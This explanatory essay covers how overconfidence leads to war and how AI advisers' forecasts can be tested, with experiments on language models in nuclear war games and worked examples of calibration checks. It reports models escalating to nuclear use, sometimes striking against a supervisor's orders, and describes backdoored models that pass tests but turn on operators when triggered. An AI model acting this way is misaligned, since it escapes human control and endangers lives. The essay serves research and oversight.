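In 2006 Dominic Johnson and other researchers published an experiment in which people played national leaders in a dispute. The players predicted where they would finish among 200 people. Those who made unprovoked attacks had predicted 60th place on average, and those who avoided war had predicted 75th. Both groups were too optimistic, since the true average had to be about 100th. The players with the highest expectations tended to do worst.

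Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012), in *Dead Certain*, report that men in that experiment were overconfident and women were not. They also caution that players may have been trying to win a game instead of choosing the policy they thought best. It is also uncertain whether confidence led players to attack, because those who already planned to attack may have predicted a high finish for that reason.

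In 2007 they ran a follow-up with more realistic crises, asking 130 men at a Californian university how they would respond, as president, to a hijacking, a Taliban resurgence and a possible coup in Latin America. For each crisis the men chose to give way, negotiate or attack, and rated their choice's chance of success from 0 to 10. The men chose to attack about a third of the time.

The more confident men tended to choose more aggressive policies, but the correlation was weak (0.19). If two men differed in both confidence and aggression, the more confident one was also the more aggressive roughly 60% of the time. The correlation nearly disappeared among Republicans alone and among Democrats alone. Much of the overall correlation seems to have arisen because Republicans were both more confident and more aggressive than Democrats, although confidence still predicted aggression in the full sample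 after the researchers controlled for political views. The study also can't show that anyone was *over*confident, because nobody knows whether the policies would have worked.

Confidence in a new weapon may be more dangerous. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, describes war games in which players on the brink of nuclear war received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. Although warned in their instructions that its effects were uncertain, players routinely overestimated the weapon, which made them more likely to strike the enemy's nuclear arsenal first. The effect was strongest among players who knew little about nuclear strategy. Schneider thinks that leaders with little military experience could make the same mistake with an AI system that predicts an easy victory.

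### Language models as national leaders

Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated countries. In an early test, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had copies of one model control eight invented nations. They tested five models this way, each starting from a neutral scenario, an invasion and a cyberattack. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), conflict grew early in every scenario with every model, and Rivera's team found no pattern that predicted when it would grow. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and nuclear attacks were rare.

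Rivera and colleagues suggested that the models escalated because they had learned from academic writing about international relations, which covers how conflicts escalate more than how they de-escalate. Nobody has confirmed this. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own war game with AI players, and in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* they still describe the cause as unknown.

In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national-security experts the same US-China crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that they wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". Later papers sometimes drop the "can be", which makes the finding sound more general than it was. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old.

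Newer models also escalate. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an action and then chose its actual action, which could differ from the one announced. Both sides moved at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

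There were 21 games and 329 turns. Each model played 12 games against the other two and both sides of one game against itself, so it played a leader 14 times. Payne's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use | Reached threats of strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
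| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by accident |

The first column includes every game in which a model chose that level or a higher one. Some higher levels are threats, so the column may overstate how often models actually used nuclear weapons. The simulation created accidents by design, sometimes replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one.

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six open-ended games. Payne acknowledges that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

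Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. Fearon's bargaining range, the set of settlements both sides would prefer to war, doesn't help if both leaders refuse to give anything up. Nuclear threats didn't produce concessions either, and opponents reduced their aggression only 25% of the time after a nuclear move.

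These results may exaggerate how aggressively models would behave outside a game. Every game ended with a winner, which could have encouraged the models to compete, and Payne gave the leaders personalities, one of them tolerant of risk. No human players faced the same scenarios, so nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons in Payne's game, although the United States and the Soviet Union never used them against each other in decades of real crises.

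Armed forces could bring these problems into their planning if they use AI-run war games to estimate how a conflict will go. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that a language model can determine both what a simulated country attempts and what happens as a result. Military planners might then mistake the model's assumptions for evidence about the enemy. Matlin thinks that, for now, such games should be used only to look for faults in AI systems.

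### Language models as advisers

An AI adviser, unlike an AI playing a leader in a game, leaves the decision to a person. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models in a role closer to an adviser's, by having them recommend an action to a named country. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, which sells AI planning tools to the American military.

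They wrote 151 scenarios. In about half of them, the country faced a crisis and had to decide how far to escalate. The options were no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, and a threat or use of nuclear force. After varying the country and the wording, they asked every model every question five times, which produced 380,560 answers.

| What changed in the escalation questions | Share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use |
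|---|---|
| The model | From 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) |
| The country it advised, averaged over the models | From 10% (United States) to 31% (North Korea) |
| Added sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike | From 1 point lower to 8 points higher, depending on the model |

Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

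Asking the same question again could matter as much as any of these changes. All five answers to the same question agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and this test, and it looks far more dangerous in the games. Part of the reason is that the games averaged about 16 turns. Even a 2% chance of nuclear use on each turn would add up to about 28% over a game:

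1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 0.28

The opponent's escalation, the deadlines and the way Payne counted threats may explain much of the rest. How often a model escalates to the nuclear level in a game is therefore a poor estimate of how often it would recommend doing so.

The effect of the country being advised is also hard to interpret. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) tested older models on questions about escalation and intervention, and found that they often recommended less aggressive actions to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. In the nuclear test, the United States received the least aggressive advice. The two tests used different models and questions, so neither supports a general rule about which countries AI advises to act more aggressively. Jensen and colleagues add that some differences may be appropriate, because countries have different nuclear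 policies. A good adviser to Pakistan, for example, would know that it threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

Even models from the same company can differ. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button* (Fitoussi, 2026) asked models whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 of their own civilians, if the strike would also kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in 27 of 32 cases when the enemy civilians were Iranian and in none when they were American. It attacked in 10 of 12 cases when it played the United States against China, but never when it played China against the United States. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. The language a model reasons in can also matter. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary of *Don't Want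 Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes 2025 tests of 12 models, including some built for step-by-step reasoning. The models that reasoned better were no safer, and models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

All these tests measure aggression rather than overconfidence, because none of them asked the models how likely their side was to win. A model can recommend an attack while estimating the odds correctly, or recommend peace while badly overestimating its side's strength. To cause a war in the way Fearon describes, advisers would have to overstate their own side's chances by enough to outweigh both sides' combined losses from fighting, and leaders would have to believe them.

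A little of the evidence is more direct. In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 tended to predict that opponents would be less aggressive than they were. Before the attack on Iran in February 2026, all five models in Li and colleagues' study predicted that the conflict would end fairly quickly and cleanly. Many human leaders expected the same, so this doesn't show that AI would have made their judgement worse.

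### Could a good adviser prevent a war?

Fearon's arithmetic also supports using AI advisers, if they are accurate. Suppose both governments in the example think they have a 65% chance of winning, and A correctly lowers its estimate to 50% after consulting its new AI adviser. A will now accept anything above 40%. B still demands at least 55%, which leaves up to 45% for A, so a deal is possible again even though only A has an accurate adviser.

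However, the other government's optimism leaves A, the realistic one, worse off. A can now get at most 45% of the territory, less than the even split two realistic governments might agree on, so its leaders may decide to keep their accurate estimate secret and bluff.

Leaders may also ignore warnings against wishful thinking. Human advisers already give them such warnings, and Trump attacked Iran despite the CIA's doubts. Schneider worries that AI could make this worse, because developers design many AI systems to inspire confidence, and those systems can hide how uncertain their recommendations are. She adds that an authoritarian leader who distrusts his generals may rely instead on an AI system that supports what he already wants to do.

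The way an AI adviser presents its estimate could help limit overconfidence. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites one experiment in which people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was, and another in which explanations led people to overrate a language model's accuracy. A range of probabilities without explanation may therefore serve a president better than a fluent argument for a single figure. Training may help too, since the cadets Kahn and colleagues studied showed less automation bias than the public.

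A well-calibrated adviser makes war less likely when leaders are too optimistic, but can make it more likely when they are too pessimistic. Before the 1991 Gulf War, most published forecasts of American casualties were at least five times too high. A more accurate forecast might have made the US government more willing to fight.

Two governments could also use the same estimate. If both believed that A had a 70% chance of winning, A would accept anything above 60% and B anything above 20%, which leaves the full 20 points of room for a deal. The room would be the same even if A's real chance were 50%. Agreement between the two estimates matters more for avoiding war than their accuracy, although a shared error could produce a very unfair deal.

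A shared estimate would be difficult to reach. A joint adviser would need both sides' secrets, but a government that revealed a weakness would hurt its position in the talks, and revealing a plan for a surprise attack would ruin the plan. An adviser that used only public information would miss much of what the two governments disagree about, though it could still help when the disagreement comes from national pride or poor analysis rather than secrets.

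States can go to war even when they agree about the odds. Powell (2006) argues that bargaining can break down when power shifts quickly. If state A has a 50% chance of winning today but expects only a 30% chance in five years, it may not trust state B to respect an even split once B is stronger. A might then attack now, even if its forecast is accurate.

### After the fighting starts

Early success can make leaders more confident than it should. Suppose an adviser thinks the enemy's army is equally likely to be weak or strong. The attacker would win the war 80% of the time against a weak army and 30% of the time against a strong one, so its overall chance of winning is 55%. Because of surprise, the opening attack would succeed 90% of the time against a weak army and 60% of the time against a strong one.

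The opening attack succeeds. The chance that the enemy is weak rises to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.60

The chance of winning the war is now 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 30% = 60%. The victory should raise the estimate by only five points, because surprise attacks often work against strong armies too. A leader who takes the victory as proof that the enemy is weak will put the chance at 80%.

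Overconfidence can prolong a war. If each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the stake by fighting on, an enemy that still puts its own chance of winning at 50% will settle for anything above 40% of the stake. An attacker that correctly estimates its chance at 60% will accept anything above 50%, so a deal is possible. An attacker that believes its chance is 80% will demand at least 70%, which is more than the enemy will concede, so the war continues.

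Losses can also make a settlement harder. People often keep fighting to justify what they have already lost, an error called the sunk-cost fallacy. A leader who avoids this error counts only future costs, but those may fall as a war goes on. If most of the damage is already done and further fighting would cost each side only 3% of the stake, the bargaining range shrinks from 20 points to six. It then disappears if each side overestimates its chance of winning by just over three points.

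There is some evidence on how a language model handles such decisions, but it comes from business. In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025), a model advised a vice-president on whether to put more money into an earlier investment. It supported this in about 46% of cases after good results and 6% after bad ones, so it largely avoided the sunk-cost error. Putting more money into a success can be sensible, but a military adviser that followed the same pattern would be most likely to recommend widening a war just after a victory, when leaders were probably already too confident.

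The model's advice depended even more on what the vice-president proposed. It recommended further investment in only 3% of cases when the vice-president wanted to invest more, and in 49% when the vice-president wanted to move the money elsewhere. In this experiment the model tended to advise against its boss's proposals, which is the opposite of the flattery Schneider fears. An adviser that habitually disagreed would also be unreliable, because a leader who proposed peace might be given arguments for continuing the war.

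When a crisis escalates quickly, leaders have less time to notice such errors. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information during a crisis.

In Payne's games, models that were ahead usually pressed on instead of securing their gains, and losing models often escalated as a deadline approached. On the second-to-last turn of one game against GPT-5.2, Claude had almost complete control of the disputed territory. It judged that it was "close to total victory" and that its opponent's resolve might be cracking. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

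## How should an outcome estimate be tested before a decision rests on it?

A military staff can catch some overconfidence before anyone acts on it, using little more than records of past operations and a few hours' work. Suppose a division plans to cross a river on 1 June and take a town on the far bank, and an AI adviser says the plan is 85% likely to succeed. (This example and its numbers are imaginary.)

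### Define success and set a date

The staff first checks what the adviser counted as success, which was any simulated battle in which the division entered the town within ten days. The commander needs the town and its railway bridge for longer than that, so the staff redefines success as the division holding both at noon on 30 June. In some of the simulated battles the enemy retakes the town in the third week, so the adviser's estimate falls to 80%.

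A vague outcome can make a forecast impossible to refute. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) retells Herodotus's story of King Croesus, who asked an oracle whether to attack the Persians. The oracle assured him that he would destroy a great empire. Croesus attacked and destroyed his own empire, which also fit the prediction.

If the government also hopes the attack will lead to a ceasefire, the staff needs to forecast that separately, because the war could continue even if the division held the bridge.

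### Find the base rate

Next, the staff looks up how often similar attacks succeeded, which gives it a starting point that doesn't depend on the adviser's assumptions. It finds 30 attacks across rivers against defended towns, and 18 of them (60%) met the same test of success. That is close to the 63% success rate of attackers with 1.5 to 3 times the defender's numbers in the battles Helmbold and Khan studied. With only 30 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the 60% figure runs from about 42% to 75%.

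The staff should decide which attacks count as similar before looking at their results. Dropping five of the failures afterwards as "not really comparable" would raise the success rate to 72%.

A government deciding whether to start a war would have a much shorter list, and therefore an even wider interval.

### Vary the uncertain inputs

The adviser's 80% assumes that the defenders fight as well as intelligence officers expect and that the enemy's reserves stay away. The staff runs the simulation again with other assumptions:

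| How well the defenders fight | Chance of success if reserves stay away | Chance of success if reserves arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Worse than expected | 95% | 70% |
| As expected | 80% | 55% |
| Better than expected | 55% | 25% |

The staff thinks the reserves are equally likely to arrive or stay away. It gives a 50% chance that the defenders fight as expected, a 25% chance that they fight better, and a 25% chance that they fight worse. The weighted average is 64%.

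The table also shows that the quality of the defenders affects the chance of success more than the reserves do. The average chance is about 83% against poor defenders and 40% against good ones, while the reserves change it from about 78% to 51%. Studying how the defenders fought in recent battles may therefore help the commander more than running the same simulation another thousand times.

If the AI adviser chose the plan from hundreds of others, its estimate of the plan's outcome is probably too high, even if all the inputs are right. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favours plans whose estimates err upward, an effect called the optimiser's curse. In that case, the staff should use a different model to test the estimate.

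### Compare the adviser with a simple rule

Suppose the developers tested the adviser on 40 past operations it had not seen, and it got a Brier score of 0.23 (lower is better). If 60% of those operations succeeded, giving each one a 60% chance would have scored 0.24. Over 40 cases, a difference that small could easily be luck, so the staff has little reason to move far from the base rate based on the adviser's estimate alone. A score of 0.15 would have been a good reason to give the estimate more weight.

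### Have a separate team argue the opposite

A second team then imagines that it is 30 June and the attack has failed, and works out how that could have happened. It notices that the division has only one set of bridging equipment, which the simulation treats as indestructible. The team puts the chance of losing the equipment at 10%. Without it the attack would fail, so the estimate falls again:

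0.9 × 64% ≈ 58%

The officers who wrote the plan have less reason to look for such gaps. The wording of the question matters too, because the officials in Friedman's survey tended to believe whichever version of a statement they saw. The staff can partly offset this tendency by asking the second team how likely the enemy is to hold the town.

Software may also help test an estimate. Probasco and colleagues mention REASON, an American intelligence research programme that evaluates and challenges analysts' conclusions. But if both teams consult the same language model, they will probably share some of its mistakes.

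The staff can now give the commander a better statement than "85% likely to succeed":

*The division has about a 60% chance of holding the town and the railway bridge at noon on 30 June. The chance is about 75% if the defenders fight worse than expected and 35% if they fight better. The adviser has not clearly beaten the base rate in tests.*

The new estimate could change the decision. Suppose a failed attack would cost twice as much as a successful one would gain. If *p* is the chance of success, attacking is worthwhile only when:

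*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 2, so *p* > 2/3

An 85% chance is well above that threshold and a 60% chance is below it. But the chance would be high enough if the defenders turned out to be poor, so the commander might wait for better intelligence instead of cancelling the attack.

### Record the forecast and score it later

Before the attack, the staff records the estimate's exact wording and probability, the date, the software version, the inputs and the name of the person who will judge the result. Nobody may change the record afterwards. Without it, people can later choose the most flattering estimate, as they could with Dupuy's forecasts for the Gulf War.

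The worse forecast can get the better score on a single result. If the division holds the town, the adviser's 80% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 and the staff's 60% forecast gets 0.16, where lower is better. If it fails, the scores are 0.64 and 0.36. If the true chance is 60%, the adviser's forecast would average 0.28 over many such attacks and the staff's 0.24, but the adviser would still get the better score in most of them.

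### What a track record can reveal

Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance to each of 20 independent predictions, and only 12 come true. The chance that a calibrated adviser would do that badly is:

Σ C(20, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(20 − *k*), for *k* = 0 to 12, ≈ 0.0004

Here C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 20 predictions come true. A calibrated adviser would perform this poorly only about 4 times in 10,000, so 20 questions can be enough to reveal severe overconfidence.

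Milder overconfidence is harder to detect. Suppose an army rejects any adviser with 15 or fewer correct predictions out of 20:

| How often the adviser's "90%" predictions come true | Chance that the army rejects the adviser |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4% |
| 80% | 37% |
| 70% | 76% |
| 60% | 95% |

An adviser whose predictions come true only 80% of the time would usually pass.

Three correct predictions in a row are weak evidence that an adviser's estimates are reliable. An adviser whose "90%" predictions come true only 60% of the time would still have a 22% chance of getting three in a row right.

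These calculations assume that the predictions are independent. Suppose instead that the 20 predictions cover four operations, and that the five predictions about each operation either all come true or all fail. A calibrated adviser would then get 12 or fewer right about 5% of the time, instead of 0.04%.

### What can stand in for more wars?

Wars provide few independent cases because they are rare, and because predictions about the same war depend on the same armies, leaders and weapons. Statisticians can estimate how much information related predictions contain. If there are *n* predictions in groups of *m*, and results within a group have a correlation of *r*, they are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

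*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

A hundred predictions about ten operations, with ten for each and a correlation of 0.3, are therefore worth about 27 independent ones.

A staff can build a longer record by scoring an adviser's predictions about parts of a plan, such as whether engineers will finish a bridge by Tuesday. But that record won't show how well the adviser judges the whole plan.

Exercises let a staff test the whole plan repeatedly against different enemy responses. But they give little evidence about when real troops will retreat or surrender, and the officers playing the enemy may not fight as the enemy would.

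An adviser can be tested on past battles, which include real fear and surprise. The test is fair only if the adviser has not already learned the results, and past battles may differ too much from the next war to show how well the adviser would do in it. Probasco and colleagues give an example from disaster mapping, where a model that learned to identify flooded buildings from images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

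Predictions about human behaviour should get extra scrutiny, because even weather forecasts, which draw on far more measurements and well-understood physical laws, are reliable only about a week ahead. Better data can't remove all the uncertainty. Thousands of coin tosses can show that the chance of heads is 50%, but they don't help predict the next one. An army should therefore test whether an adviser's probabilities are accurate and useful rather than expect certainty.

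### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense already requires three checks on models that support its decisions, including combat models, under *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024). Verification tests whether the software matches its designers' description. Validation assesses how accurately the model represents the real world for its intended use. Accreditation is an official decision that the model is acceptable for a specific purpose, so a model accredited for comparing two weapons still needs separate accreditation for forecasting a war.

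The people who carry out these checks must record the date, the model's version, its data sources, its assumptions and its limitations. How much they test depends on how important and risky the decision is. The Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. This matters because many forecasts of the Gulf War and the war in Ukraine were wrong due to errors about the enemy's troops.

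The rules set no minimum accuracy and don't require anyone to score a model's forecasts after a war. They treat estimates of a model's uncertainty as a supplement, although a commander needs to know how uncertain the result is. They also don't guarantee good testing. Probasco and colleagues cite a 2022 review which found that researchers had adequately validated few tactical or operational models other than physics-based ones.

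These rules clearly cover an AI adviser that runs a combat simulation, but it is less clear whether they cover a language model that writes "85%" without simulating anything.

The Pentagon's best-known AI policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that the directive doesn't extend to software that analyses intelligence, recommends targets or ranks courses of action.

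President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required a review every year after that. It also gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national-security AI, and called for a plan that includes an AI test range. But the memorandum also directs agencies to provide the most advanced models "without delay", so officials will be under pressure to finish testing quickly. The directive's update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

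CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the updated directive should cover software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, as well as the drones and missiles it controls. Even then, the directive probably wouldn't cover an AI adviser that only estimates whether a plan will work.

In the defence act for the 2026 financial year, Congress also directed a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

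The Senate's June draft for 2027 would have barred the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The draft did not define those levels. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

### Human involvement and other safeguards

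In November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed on a similar principle, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. Neither side has explained how the understanding will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

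Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the two governments had already agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The channel could help them manage a crisis after a system fails.

Human involvement could stop a machine from starting a war by itself, but it doesn't make an adviser's estimate more accurate. In the river example, a human makes the decision whether or not anyone has checked the 85% estimate. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that the operator and the chain of command are responsible for the lawful use of AI. Commanders can meet that responsibility only if they know how well the adviser has performed.

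CSET, the Georgetown centre that published *Beyond Targeting*, recommends more practical safeguards. Commanders would decide when and where their forces may use an AI adviser. Its operators would need training, with exams for those involved in lethal operations. Units would have to renew their certification regularly and share performance data with specialists. Each unit would have an officer responsible for AI, who would record errors and harm.

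Regular certification is especially useful because an adviser's accuracy can change when the enemy changes tactics or the developer updates the software. Incident records are less useful on their own, because a report of 12 failed forecasts doesn't show whether the adviser is good unless it also gives the total number of forecasts.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to name one person accountable for each attack in which AI recommends targets or lethal force. They would also require operators to review every target the AI proposes, and developers to preserve readable records of the system's reasoning. They call for more testing, including realistic simulations with time pressure and a risk of escalation. They also want standards that systems must meet before the Pentagon buys them.

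Most of these measures concern targeting and whether the system follows its operators' intentions, but an adviser can follow those intentions and still be wrong about who will win. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also warn that someone could tamper with a model so that it behaves normally in tests but acts against its operators when a trigger appears. A good track record can't rule out such tampering, so the Pentagon also needs to protect the model and its training data.

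### Is there time to test?

The main objection to testing is that it takes time, which an enemy can use. Annett (2026) argues in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* that the advantage in war is shifting towards armed forces that can act at computer speed. CSIS similarly warns that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" on autonomous weapons, because Russia is already using them in Ukraine and learning from each engagement.

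Armed forces can do most of the testing before a war, which matters because delay can lead to deaths. They can collect base rates, test the adviser on past operations it has not seen and have it make predictions during exercises. CSIS itself recommends experimenting in exercises now, with systematic evaluation, so that the military knows how its systems behave before the next conflict starts. Annett also wants measures of decision quality.

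The remaining checks are short. If each day's delay reduces the river attack's chance of success by two percentage points, a six-hour check reduces it by half a point. In the example, the checks lowered the estimate from 85% to about 60%, enough to change the decision.

Some decisions can't wait six hours. A ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to an incoming missile, so it should use software that has already passed tests on that task. A government planning to start a war usually has weeks or months to prepare, and can spend some of that time checking the forecast.
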